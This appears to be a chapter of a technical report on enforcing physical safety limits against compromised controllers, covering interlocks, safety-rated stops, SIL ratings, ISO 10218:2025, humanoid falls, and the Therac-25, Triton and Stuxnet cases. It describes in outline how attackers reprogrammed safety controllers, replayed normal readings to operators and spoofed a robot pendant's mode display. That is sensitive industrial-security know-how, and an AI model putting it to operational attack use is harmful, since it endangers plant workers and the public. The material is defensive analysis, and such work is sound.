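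Giraldo and colleagues warn that adjusting an adaptive limit with software in the actuator turns a simple physical constraint into a logical one and gives attackers a new target. They propose instead installing several sets of actuators, each with a fixed range, and having the attack detector switch between them with an analog signal. This protects the limits themselves, but the choice of actuator still depends on the detector, and Giraldo and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that an attacker who stays close to the plant's expected behaviour can escape detection. An adaptive limit also depends on accurate sensor readings, unlike a fixed one.

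Some mechanical devices adapt without software. In a relief valve, a spring presses a disc against an opening in a pressure vessel. If the opening is 1 square centimetre and the spring pushes with 100 newtons, the disc lifts when the pressure inside is 10 bar above the pressure outside. Below that, the valve stays shut and doesn't affect performance. Nobody can change the spring over a network, but someone on site can change it with a spanner. Like the overflow pipe in the opening section, the valve needs enough capacity and a safe place to discharge.

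A mechanical overspeed trip stops a turbine from spinning dangerously fast. A spring holds a weight inside the spinning shaft. The force pulling the weight outwards grows with the square of the speed, so a 10 per cent rise in speed increases the force by 21 per cent. At the trip speed, the weight overcomes the spring, moves outwards and strikes a lever that shuts off the steam. The trip doesn't rely on a sensor reading that an attacker could forge, but it may stick after years without use, so operators have to test it.

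An end stop is a solid block at the end of a moving axis's permitted travel. It limits position, which a speed limit can't do. A 50-kilogram carriage hits it with 25 joules of energy at 1 metre per second and 100 joules at 2 metres per second. The designer has to assume the highest speed that the motor can produce, because a compromised controller may repeatedly drive the carriage into the stop at that speed. An end stop can't move, so it protects a person only if they stay on the far side of it.

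### Nonlinear plants and robots

*Sampling based Computation of Viability Domain to Prevent Safety Violations by Attackers* (Garg, Cardenas and Sanfelice, 2021) extends the choice of limits to nonlinear plants. It divides the actuators into vulnerable ones, which an attacker can command freely within their limits, and secure ones, which the attacker can't reach. The secure actuators must be able to keep the state from moving outwards at every point on the boundary of the permitted set, whatever the vulnerable actuators do.

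No computer can check infinitely many points, so the method checks a finite sample and requires an extra margin at each point, large enough to cover the most the condition could change between neighbouring points. If any point fails, the method reduces the limits on the vulnerable actuators, then tries a smaller permitted set, and then takes more samples.

In a simulated example with three state variables and two actuators, the method used 3,062 sample points and cut the limit on the vulnerable actuator from 20 to 7.5. Attacks with limits of 20 and 15 pushed the state out of the safe set, but four different attacks with a limit of 7.5 did not. This plant is unstable on its own, so a fixed limit alone could not have made it safe. Safety also depends on the secure actuator, which needs a trusted controller and accurate readings of the state.

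Garg and colleagues say that the method scales well because the amount of computation depends on the number of sample points, which the designer chooses. But that choice is limited, because the points have to be close enough together for the margin to be useful. Halving the distance between points takes about four times as many of them with three state variables, and about 2,000 times as many with the 12 variables of a six-joint arm.

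An alternative to a fixed limit is to filter the commands. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) describes such a filter, designed using an ellipsoid around the reachable set. A filter can weaken a rapidly oscillating command more than a steady one, whereas a fixed limit applies equally to both. If the filter runs as software, however, it needs the same protection as any other software on the command path.

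*Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues, 2023) models a real water-treatment testbed in which three tanks feed one another, combining continuous changes in the water levels with the on-off logic of the pumps and valves. It proves that the plant is safe without attacks, but that an attacker who controls a single actuator can make it unsafe. For example, if the attacker keeps the first pump off, the second tank runs low because the third stage draws water constantly, and an upper limit on the pump would not prevent this.

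Castellanos and colleagues reprogrammed the PLCs and proved that the new design was safe against any attack on one actuator. They also showed that nothing the PLCs did could keep the plant safe if two or more actuators were compromised. The safety proof assumes that the PLCs themselves are not compromised, so it covers an attacker who has taken over one actuator's connection but not one who has taken over a PLC.

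The same paper includes a wheeled robot that must stay within radio range of its operator while an attacker controls its steering. A rule sets the robot's forward speed so that it reverses when facing away from the operator and drives forwards when facing towards them. The robot therefore provably never gets further away, however the attacker steers. But a robot that can never move away from its operator isn't much use, and the rule needs the robot's true position and heading.

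For robot arms, mechanical limits on force and energy are simpler, though each leaves some hazards uncovered. A slip clutch connects a motor to a joint by friction and slips when the torque gets too high. If the joint has to lift 5 kilograms at a distance of half a metre, the clutch must hold at least 25 newton-metres, ignoring the weight of the arm. A clutch set to slip at 30 newton-metres lets the robot's empty hand push with up to 60 newtons at half a metre. But 10 centimetres from the joint, where somebody's fingers might get caught, the same torque produces 300 newtons. The clutch also doesn't remove the energy of an arm that is already moving. If 5 kilograms of arm hit somebody at 2 metres per second, they have 10 joules of kinetic energy.

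A low-power motor limits how quickly the arm gains energy. A motor with an output of 20 watts can supply at most 20 joules in a second. That is enough to accelerate 5 kilograms from rest to 2.8 metres per second, so either the gearing or a safety-rated speed limit in separate electronics must also cap the arm's top speed. The same motor can lift a 5-kilogram load no faster than 0.4 metres per second.

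## Hardware interlocks and safety-rated stops

An interlock is a device that makes an action physically impossible unless a stated condition holds. Unlike a weak, slow motor, which limits a machine even when nobody is near it, an interlock can leave the machine at full power most of the time. For example, a factory can put a fast arm behind a fence and fit the gate with an interlock that cuts power to the motors whenever somebody opens it.

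### From the gate to the motor

The switch on the gate has two contacts, both closed while the gate is shut. Each contact is part of its own circuit, or channel, leading to a safety relay in the control cabinet. While current flows in both channels, the safety relay powers the electromagnets of two contactors. A contactor is a heavy-duty switch that closes when its electromagnet has power and springs open when it doesn't. The two contactors are wired one after the other in the cable to the motors, so either can cut the power alone.

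Opening the gate pulls both contacts apart, which stops the current in both channels. The safety relay then switches off the electromagnets, the contactors spring open and the motors lose power. The robot's controller may receive a signal that the gate is open, but it cannot close the contactors.

Current flows through the channels whenever the robot is running, so a cut wire, a loose terminal or a power failure also stops it. If the switch had to send a current to stop the robot, a cut wire would go unnoticed until somebody opened the gate and the robot kept moving.

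The circuit has two of each part because a single contact can stick. For example, a surge can weld a contactor shut. The second contactor still cuts the power, so the gate seems to work and nobody notices the weld. The safety relay therefore checks both contactors every time they should have opened. Each contactor has a small extra contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that can't close if a main contact has welded. If this extra contact stays open, the relay prevents the robot from restarting. The relay also locks the robot out if one channel opens and the other doesn't.

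Duplicate contactors would be worth much less without the checks. Suppose each contactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of welding in any year, independently of the other. After ten years without checks, the chance that both have welded is about 1 in 10,000. If workers open the gate every day and the relay checks the contactors each time, the stop fails only if both weld within the same day, and the chance of that in ten years is about 1 in 36.5 million. One surge could still weld both at once, so designers also fit fuses.

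The arm coasts after the contactors open. If it takes half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second gets 0.8 metres past the gate in that time. The gate must be more than 0.8 metres from the arm, or a lock must hold the gate shut until the arm has stopped.

### How people get past interlocks

A gate interlock protects only people who use the gate. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese factory. Unhooking the safety fence would have disconnected the robot's power, but Urada climbed over the fence instead. He then accidentally activated the robot, and its arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know that they could have stopped the robot by opening the fence.

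In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail in much the same way to clear scrap metal from the floor. He apparently thought the back end of the robot was safe, but it crushed him. According to Posch, he had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

Nothing in Posch's account suggests that either interlock failed. The interlock on Urada's fence ensured only that the robot had no power while the fence was open, and the fence stayed shut. The harm came from a person standing next to a live robot, which was still possible with the fence shut. The sixth premise in the opening section, that the invariant excludes the harm, therefore did not hold.

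One remedy is to detect the person instead of the gate, using a light curtain, laser scanner or pressure-sensitive mat that can cut the power however somebody got in. Designers also have to plan for someone who enters properly and is still inside when a colleague closes the gate. The robot should then stay off until somebody presses a reset button from a spot outside the fence with a view of the whole area. In a trapped-key system, the same key opens the gate and turns on the power, so a worker who takes it inside knows that nobody can start the robot.

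Other remedies make the switch harder to bypass. A coded switch responds only to its own tag, whereas a simple magnetic switch responds to any magnet. But workers usually bypass an interlock because it stops them from doing their job. A technician teaching an arm to place a part within a millimetre needs to be close to the arm while it moves. If the only choices are full speed with the gate shut or no power with the gate open, somebody will eventually bypass the switch.

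Robots have a manual mode that limits their speed and works only while the technician holds an enabling switch halfway down. Releasing the switch or squeezing it harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. Providing this mode probably does more good than making the guard's interlock switch harder to defeat, because technicians who can move the robot with the guard open have no reason to bypass the interlock.

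### The Therac-25

Manufacturers can also remove interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced some of the machine's hardware interlocks with software.

AECL's earlier Therac-20 could run without its computer, which only added convenience. Independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation elsewhere in the machine. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to include all of this hardware.

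AECL left programming errors out of its March 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

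Leveson and Turner give the most detail on two of these accidents, both at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays, corrected it to "e" for electrons and turned on the beam. If an operator made this correction quickly, one part of the program registered the new mode while another kept the old settings, so the turntable in the path of the beam no longer matched the beam. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The display showed an underdose, so the operator told the machine to proceed. The patient died five months later. In April the same thing happened to a second patient, who died within three weeks.

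The Therac-25 had an interlock that shut off the beam, but it took about 0.3 seconds to act. By then the patient had received the overdose, and the machine had already left the recoverable set.

A Therac-20 at the University of Chicago had the same software bug that killed patients in Tyler, Texas. Whenever a new class of students started using the machine, it blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, traced this to the way the students edited prescriptions. The bug did no more than blow fuses in Chicago because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The circuits also hid the bug. Fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine, and nobody had found out why.

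Leveson and Turner warn against blaming an accident on a single cause, and the missing hardware interlock was not the only problem in the Therac-25 accident in Tyler, Texas. The error message, "Malfunction 54", meant nothing to the operator, the video monitor was unplugged, and AECL had told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. But hardware that blocked the beam would have worked despite these problems. After a recall in 1987, AECL included hardware safeguards against software errors in its redesign.

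Thirty years later, Leveson, in *The Therac-25*, observed that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### Stop functions in modern drives

A motor's drive, the electronics that supply its power, now often includes safety functions that can replace contactors. Engineers sort stops into three categories. A category 0 stop removes power at once and lets the machine coast or brake mechanically. A category 1 stop uses the motor to brake and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brakes with the motor but leaves the power on so the motor can hold its position. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

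Safe torque off is the drive function for a category 0 stop. A motor turns because transistors in the drive switch on and off in a precise order, which creates a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so the motor can't keep turning under power. This is faster than opening a contactor, and no contacts wear out. If two transistors fail in the wrong combination, the motor can still jerk once. A motor with four pairs of magnetic poles turns at most 45 degrees when this happens, which moves a joint geared down 100 to 1 by less than half a degree. The motor's terminals may also stay live, so an electrician still needs a switch that disconnects them.

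Cutting torque is dangerous on a vertical axis, where the motor holds up the load. If the brake needs 0.1 seconds to grip, the load falls 5 centimetres and reaches about 1 metre per second before the brake starts to slow it. If the brake is worn, the load may keep falling. A category 1 stop avoids the drop by applying the brake while the motor is still holding the load. The motor needs power to do this, so a counterweight or a second brake may be needed in case the supply fails.

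Safe stop 1 is the drive function for a category 1 stop. In its simplest form, the machine starts braking and a timer cuts the torque after a fixed delay. This is adequate if a trustworthy component does the braking, but a compromised controller could accelerate the axis instead. If the axis is moving at 1 m/s and the controller accelerates it at 2 m/s² during a half-second delay, it travels 0.75 metres and doubles its speed before the timer cuts the torque. In a better version, the drive monitors the speed throughout and cuts the torque as soon as the axis fails to slow down as planned.

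Safely limited speed triggers a stop when the motor exceeds a set limit, so the motor can briefly run faster than that limit. With a limit of 0.25 m/s and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, an axis under a hostile acceleration of 2 m/s² can reach 0.45 m/s. A designer who calculates the force of a collision from the limit alone will underestimate it.

### Safety instrumented systems and integrity levels

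A refinery or chemical plant uses a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that shuts the plant down when a limit is passed. For instance, a temperature sensor on a reactor might send its reading to a dedicated computer, called a logic solver, which closes the fuel valve if the reactor gets too hot. None of these parts should also serve the ordinary control system, because a single fault could then both cause the overheating and disable the protection.

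Such a system may do nothing for years, so engineers rate it by the probability that it will fail when needed, which they classify by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions in frequent or constant use, as on most robots, they measure dangerous failures per hour instead.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
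| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The hazard determines the required safety integrity level (SIL). Suppose the reactor's ordinary controls let it overheat once every 10 years, and the owner will accept an explosion no more than once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which falls within SIL 2.

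The SIL a safety system reaches depends as much on how often it is tested as on the quality of its parts. If a shut-off valve sticks open once in 100 years on average and a technician tests it every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for an average of six months. The valve is therefore unavailable about 0.5 per cent of the time, which is within the SIL 2 band. With a test every ten years, the figure is nearly 5 per cent and the valve only reaches SIL 1.

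These calculations cover accidents but not an intruder who waits until the shutdown system is out of service for maintenance and then overheats the reactor. Many logic solvers are programmable, so an attacker may also target the safety system itself, as in the Triton attack described in the next section.

### ISO 10218:2025

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation. Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the working group behind the standard, says that the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions and the 2025 edition requires more than 20. She adds in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that every manufacturer has gaps to close, and she expects the old edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

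The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) includes emergency and protective stops, speed monitoring, monitored standstill, and limits on stopping time and distance. The stopping limits matter because a robot's stopping distance can grow as its brakes wear, and a fence that was once far enough away could then be too close. The standard also has a section on moving the robot without drive power, which may be needed to free someone pinned under a stopped arm.

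*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the two editions clause by clause. The new edition divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving structure of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions need only reach SIL 1, or performance level b on the parallel scale that machine builders use. All other robots are Class II and need SIL 2 or performance level d. The lower requirement makes small robots cheaper to build, but the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric expects the limits on strength and speed to rule out Class I robots for many jobs in industries such as car making and metallurgy.

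The automation company KEBA writes in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* that one way to meet the Class II requirement is SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That limit is about one failure in 260 years of continuous running. A factory with 100 such robots could expect one to lose a given safety function every two or three years, though the failure would hurt someone only if they needed that function before it was repaired.

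The 2011 edition did not mention cybersecurity. Manufacturers must now assess cyber threats, and Hartmann and colleagues list secure communication interfaces, user authentication and encryption among the measures for threats that could create a risk. These measures would make an attack like the one on PolyScope 5 harder, but they do not limit what the controller can do once an attacker has taken it over.

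Settings such as a maximum speed also need protection. The standard provides for checksums, which are numbers calculated from the settings to show whether they have changed. An ordinary checksum detects accidental changes, but an intruder who can rewrite a setting may also be able to calculate a new checksum. This weakness matters more as software takes over from hardware. The standard recognises both mechanical and software-based limits on a robot's movement, and Hartmann and colleagues see a potential shift from mechanical limits, such as the end stops in the previous section, to software-based ones.

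### Limits for robots that touch people

Some robots work without a fence. One way to protect people nearby is to slow or stop the robot as someone approaches, using a distance calculation like the one in the section on safety invariants. Another is power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it from injuring anyone. ISO published limits on force, pressure and speed for such contact in the specification ISO/TS 15066 in 2016, and moved most of that specification into ISO 10218-2 in 2025.

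The force limits differ by part of the body and derive from tests of when pressure starts to hurt. To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring. If its stiffness is *k* and the robot hits it at speed *v*, the peak force is

*F* = *v*√(*μk*),

where *μ* combines the two masses: 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body).

Suppose the force limit for the chest is 150 newtons, its stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and 40 kilograms of body move with it. If the robot's moving part has a mass of 10 kilograms, *μ* is 8 kilograms and the speed limit is 0.34 m/s. With a 5-kilogram moving part, the limit would be 0.45 m/s. If the person's back is against a wall and they can't move away, *μ* rises to the full 10 kilograms of the heavier part and its speed limit falls to 0.30 m/s. The motor may keep pushing after the impact, so the robot also needs a limit on sustained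 force, which is lower because people tolerate a brief force better.

The pressure a robot exerts depends on its tool. A force of 100 newtons produces 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres of padding, but 1,000 on a blade edge of a tenth of a square centimetre. This is one reason ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only a whole application, including the tool and the task, can be safe to work beside. The Binghamton group's arm with its knife would be a different application from the same arm with a sponge.

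### Robots that fall without power

A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so a category 0 stop makes it fall over. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. If an 80-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 630 joules, more than 60 times the energy of the moving arm in the previous section.

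A category 1 stop could let a standing biped kneel before the power goes off. But kneeling requires working balance software, which is part of the controller that the stop is supposed to protect people from. An arm with good brakes can reach a safe state without its controller, but a standing biped can do so only if its designers build that state into the mechanics.

Existing standards omit this hazard. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, as ISO noted when members proposed a new standard. The resulting draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), covers any industrial mobile robot, legged or wheeled, that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It leaves installation to a second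 part and excludes homes and public places.

In June 2026 the draft was still at an early stage, out for committee consultation. Carole Franklin, who directs standards at the US Association for Advancing Automation, told ZDNet Korea (*휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish it around May 2028.

Buyers could easily confuse this standard with another new one, which measures how well walking robots perform on stairs, slopes and flat ground. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), a Russian news report, announced it in September as the first international standard for testing walking robots. ISO (2026) states that the performance standard is not intended for verifying safety requirements, so a robot could score well on its tests and still crush somebody when its battery fails.

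Mint describes manufacturers' own solutions. The founder of Neura Robotics says its 176-pound humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. That would protect people nearby if it works reliably, but the article gives no test results. Dexmate puts its robots on wheeled bases with the battery low down, so they stay upright without power. Agility's humanoids already work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

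## Keeping the safety system independent of the controller

A shutdown system can protect a reactor from a compromised controller only if the attacker can't take over the shutdown system as well. This is the second premise from the opening section, that whoever holds the controller cannot alter the enforcement layer. A spring-loaded relief valve meets this condition because it has no connection to any computer. But many modern shutdown systems are computers, and engineers connect them to other computers to program, monitor and repair them.

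Even in separate cabinets, the two systems may have a lot in common.

| What they share | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Network | An intruder on the controller can send messages to the safety system. |
| Engineering workstation | Whoever takes over the computer that programs both systems can reprogram both. |
| Configuration tool | One stolen password or one flaw in the tool exposes both sets of settings. |
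| Sensors | One false reading can make the controller overheat the reactor and stop the safety system from noticing. |
| Power supply | A power failure stops the controller and any safety function that needs power, such as emergency cooling. |
| Processor | Malicious code may spread from the control program to the safety program unless the chip keeps them apart. |
| Supplier | Both products may have the same flaw, and the same technician's laptop may connect to both. |

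### What an attacker does to the arithmetic

Suppose a fault makes a reactor start to overheat once every ten years. The alarm that should bring an operator fails one time in ten, and the shutdown system fails one time in 200, which is within SIL 2. The chance of an explosion each year is then 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/200, or 5 in 100,000.

Multiplying the three numbers is valid only if the failures are independent. An attacker who has taken over the controller can cause the overheating and silence the alarm, which leaves only the shutdown system to prevent an explosion, so the chance of an explosion is 1 in 200 for each attack. If the attacker has also taken over the shutdown system, none of the safeguards in the calculation can prevent the explosion.

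The owner therefore needs to know how likely an intruder on the controller is to reach the shutdown system too. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10, and an intruder who wants to cause an explosion compromises the controller once in 100 years. The chance of an explosion in each attack is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/200, or about 10.5 per cent. Attacks therefore add about 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an explosion, about 20 times the risk from accidents.

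Better valves would hardly help. Even if the shutdown system failed only one time in 2,000, the chance of an explosion in each attack would still be about 10 per cent. If the intruder could never reach the shutdown system, the chance would fall to 0.5 per cent with the original valves. These inputs are invented, and nobody has good real figures. A SIL rating covers only the 1 in 200 chance that the shutdown system fails without being attacked, so a plant can raise its rating and remain almost as exposed to attack.

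### Triton

In 2017, attackers reprogrammed safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line, ran the plant's safety instrumented system. The attackers gained access to the engineering workstation used to program them and from there installed malware on the controllers, now known as Triton, that could disable the plant's safety functions.

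The plant shut down unexpectedly in June, and staff blamed a mechanical problem with the safety system. When the plant shut down again in August, investigators found the malware. Some of the controllers had detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and gone to their safe state, which stopped the plant, and nobody was hurt.

The processors' cross-check is meant to catch hardware faults, but in this case it caught a mistake by the attackers. If they had installed working code on every processor, the cross-check would have passed and the plant would have kept running without protection. The first shutdown gave the owner about two months' warning, but a safety system that trips for no obvious reason looks much like one with a faulty component.

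Each controller also had a physical key switch, with one position for normal running and another that allowed programming. Nobody could have turned the switch remotely, but someone had left several keys in a position that gave the attackers access.

### The protection system at Natanz

An early variant of the Stuxnet malware turned a protection system against the machines it protected, the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. These centrifuges spun in groups of 164, called cascades. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*, a crashing centrifuge sends out a pulse that can destroy others in its cascade, so fast valves isolate the failing machine within milliseconds when a sensor detects dangerous vibration.

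Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that broke often, and that the protection system allowed a cascade to keep running while technicians replaced the broken ones. Cutting off several centrifuges raised the gas pressure in the others, so the engineers added exhaust valves to relieve it. The plant relied on these valves constantly, which made a system that would normally sit idle until an emergency part of everyday production.

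Symantec dates the early variant of Stuxnet to November 2007 at the latest. It took over the industrial controllers that ran the protection system, each of which handled up to six centrifuge cascades. The malware closed the valves that let gas out of a cascade and kept the exhaust valves shut, so gas flowed in and the pressure rose. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed normal readings recorded earlier.

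Each group of centrifuges had an exhaust valve with its own pressure controller, in a separate device. The separate hardware did not make this device independent, because the compromised main controller could change its settings over a data link. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers used this link to make the device treat any pressure as normal.

At Natanz the attackers disabled the protection system and also gained control of its actuators. Six cascades have 984 centrifuges with three fast valves each, so one controller could close nearly 3,000 valves in any combination. By contrast, an intruder who takes over a switch that can only cut a pump's power can do no more than stop the pump or leave it running. Designers should therefore give a safety system only the powers it needs, and check whether any combination of its outputs could cause harm.

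Langner thinks the attackers themselves ended each run before it became catastrophic, because destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once would have exposed them. Nothing in his account suggests that engineering limited the damage. The number of centrifuges the attack broke is unclear.

A later variant attacked the centrifuges' motors and left the protection system alone. It raised the rotors' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. Stress on the rotors grows with the square of the speed, so it rose by about 80 per cent. The protection system could not prevent the first rotors from breaking, but if they did, it could still isolate them and relieve the pressure, or in the worst case empty the cascade.

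The motors could reach 100,000 revolutions per minute, far more than the plant needed. A fixed limit of the kind described in the section on actuators, such as a motor or power supply that physically couldn't exceed the normal speed, would have prevented the overspeed part of this attack. It would not have prevented the other part, which slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop and sped them up again, taking the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and may break.

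### Safety settings in robots

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues tested how much of a robot's safety depends on its software. They gained complete control over a network of the main computer of an IRB 140, a six-axis ABB arm that works inside a cage.

The arm also had a separate safety board, made mostly of relays and simple circuits that users could not reprogram. The emergency stop, the enabling switch on the handheld control unit and the key that selects manual or automatic mode connected to it by wire. None of the reported attacks altered this board.

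The researchers instead changed the screen on the handheld unit to show that the robot was in manual mode with its motors off, when it was in automatic mode with its motors on. Somebody who trusted the screen might have walked up to an arm that an attacker could start at any moment. The emergency stop would still have worked, but Quarta and colleagues point out that a person may react too slowly to a sudden movement. A lamp wired directly to the motor contactors would have shown the motors' true state whatever the software displayed.

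The risk is greater if the mode switch is software. On ABB's YuMi, a two-armed robot that works beside people without a cage, operators changed mode on the screen rather than with a key. Quarta and colleagues had no YuMi to test, but they found evidence in its software that an intruder could change the mode without the operator's involvement. They also warn that robots may store speed limits and brake characteristics as settings that software can change.

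ABB confirmed all the reported vulnerabilities and patched or mitigated them, and *Rogue Robots*, an earlier report on the same research, praises the company for welcoming the researchers' suggestions. ABB defended one weakness as intentional, saying that the robot's password system was meant more to prevent users' mistakes than to provide security. That is a reasonable goal for a safety engineer, but it meant the passwords couldn't be relied on to keep intruders out. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, a thesis that includes a teardown of an industrial collaborative robot, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) complains more broadly that manufacturers aren't accountable for security, so the burden falls on the factories that use their robots.

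Quarta and colleagues surveyed 50 robotics specialists and received 20 replies. About 60 per cent had customised their robots' safety measures, and 76 per cent had never commissioned a professional security assessment. The sample is too small to describe the industry, but it suggests that a robot's safety settings may not be the ones its maker tested.

### One system or two

Engineers disagree about how far to separate control and safety. In an integrated design, one supplier provides both systems, which share a programming tool and a network, though the safety logic usually runs on its own processors. In a separate design, the two systems often come from different suppliers and exchange few signals or none.

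Integrating the safety system with the controller is cheaper, because staff learn one tool and stock one set of spare parts. It also avoids some mistakes in setting up signals between the two. If two separate systems exchange 500 signals and engineers set up one in 200 wrongly, the plant starts with two or three wrong signals, and one of them might be the signal that shows operators a trip is out of service.

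An integrated system can also find faults sooner. If the controller and the safety system each have a temperature sensor, software can compare the two readings continuously and report a difference. Without the comparison, a stuck safety sensor might go unnoticed until the next test.

Supporters of separation reply that the shared tool and network give an intruder a route to both systems. Integrated products have passwords and internal barriers to block that route, but those barriers are usually software too. Using separate suppliers also makes it less likely that one flaw affects both systems.

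The better choice depends largely on how often the owner expects an intruder. In the earlier reactor example, if integration halves the shutdown system's failure rate to one in 400 through better diagnostics, the risk of an accidental explosion falls by 2.5 in 100,000 a year. But if integration also raises the chance that an intruder on the controller reaches the shutdown system from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, the chance of an explosion in each attack rises from about 2.5 to 10.2 per cent. Integration is then safer only if intruders attack the controller less than about once in 3,000 years. Different guesses would move the break-even point, but people who disagree about integration may actually disagree about how common attacks are.

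Buying separate control and safety systems doesn't guarantee that they stay separate. If a technician connects both to the same network for convenience, the owner loses much of the benefit of separation. An integrated system with a dedicated programming computer that is kept locked away might be harder to attack than two systems connected this way.

### Making the layer hard to change

The simplest remedy is a key switch that prevents reprogramming unless someone turns it by hand. A technician then has to walk to the cabinet for every change, which is why keys get left in the programming position. An alarm should sound whenever the key is in that position, preferably triggered over its own wire. If the key only signals the safety controller's software to refuse changes, malicious code already running there may ignore the signal. A key that physically disconnects the programming line avoids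 this weakness, though it can't remove code that an attacker installed earlier.

A one-way link lets the safety system send data to the outside world without receiving any. In one common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the safety system's end and only a light detector at the other, so the control room can receive every temperature and trip status but can't send anything back. This keeps much of the diagnostic benefit of integration, because the control system can compare its own readings with those it receives. Operators can't use the link to reset a trip, so they need wired buttons for that.

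One-way links don't stop malware that somebody carries in on a laptop or memory stick. The early Stuxnet variant reached its target this way, and Langner argues that those who responded to Stuxnet by emphasizing isolated networks, antivirus software and patches failed to understand the attack. The computer used to program a safety system needs as much protection as the safety system itself. Staff should use that computer for nothing else and keep it disconnected when it isn't in use.

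The most robust trips have no program for an attacker to change. For example, a pressure switch can open a circuit when a diaphragm bends far enough, cutting power to a relay that then closes the fuel valve. An attacker would have to be on site to alter it. But relays suit simple rules such as "stop above 12 bar" much better than rules that combine several measurements, and a plain pressure switch can't report that it has stuck. A plant can use a programmable system for most hazards and add a relay trip for the few that could kill people.

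### Asking which safeguards an attacker can disable

Owners can't make every safeguard independent of every computer, so they need to know where independence matters most. Most hazardous plants already have a process hazard analysis (PHA) to start from. To produce one, a team goes through the plant section by section and writes down what could go wrong, what could cause it and which safeguards would prevent harm.

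In a security PHA review, the team goes through the same list of scenarios and asks, for each one, whether an attacker could cause the initial fault through a computer and disable every safeguard the same way. If so, the attacker could cause the accident without going near the plant. The team should then add at least one safeguard that no computer can disable or, if that isn't practical, require much stronger security for the computers involved.

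In the reactor example, an attacker could stop the cooling through the controller, silence the alarm and, if the shutdown system is programmable and reachable, disable that too. A relief valve would still keep the pressure from rising to a dangerous level. If the fault could start only when someone opened a hand-operated valve, the attacker would need a person on site.

The original list may leave out scenarios that an attacker would choose. Safety teams often dismiss simultaneous independent faults as too unlikely, but an attacker can cause them together. For example, a relief valve designed for one of three feed pumps sticking on and delivering 10 kilograms a second may be too small if an attacker runs all three, which can deliver 30. The team has to check the size of each safeguard as well as whether it has a network connection.

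Cyber-informed engineering, an approach developed at Idaho National Laboratory, applies this reasoning during plant design. Engineers start with the worst consequences and look for physical changes that would make them impossible or less severe. For instance, they might choose smaller feed pumps so that all three together can't overwhelm the relief valve. Changing the pumps on a drawing usually costs much less than replacing them in a finished plant, where the owner may have to stop production.

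### Learned models and safety functions

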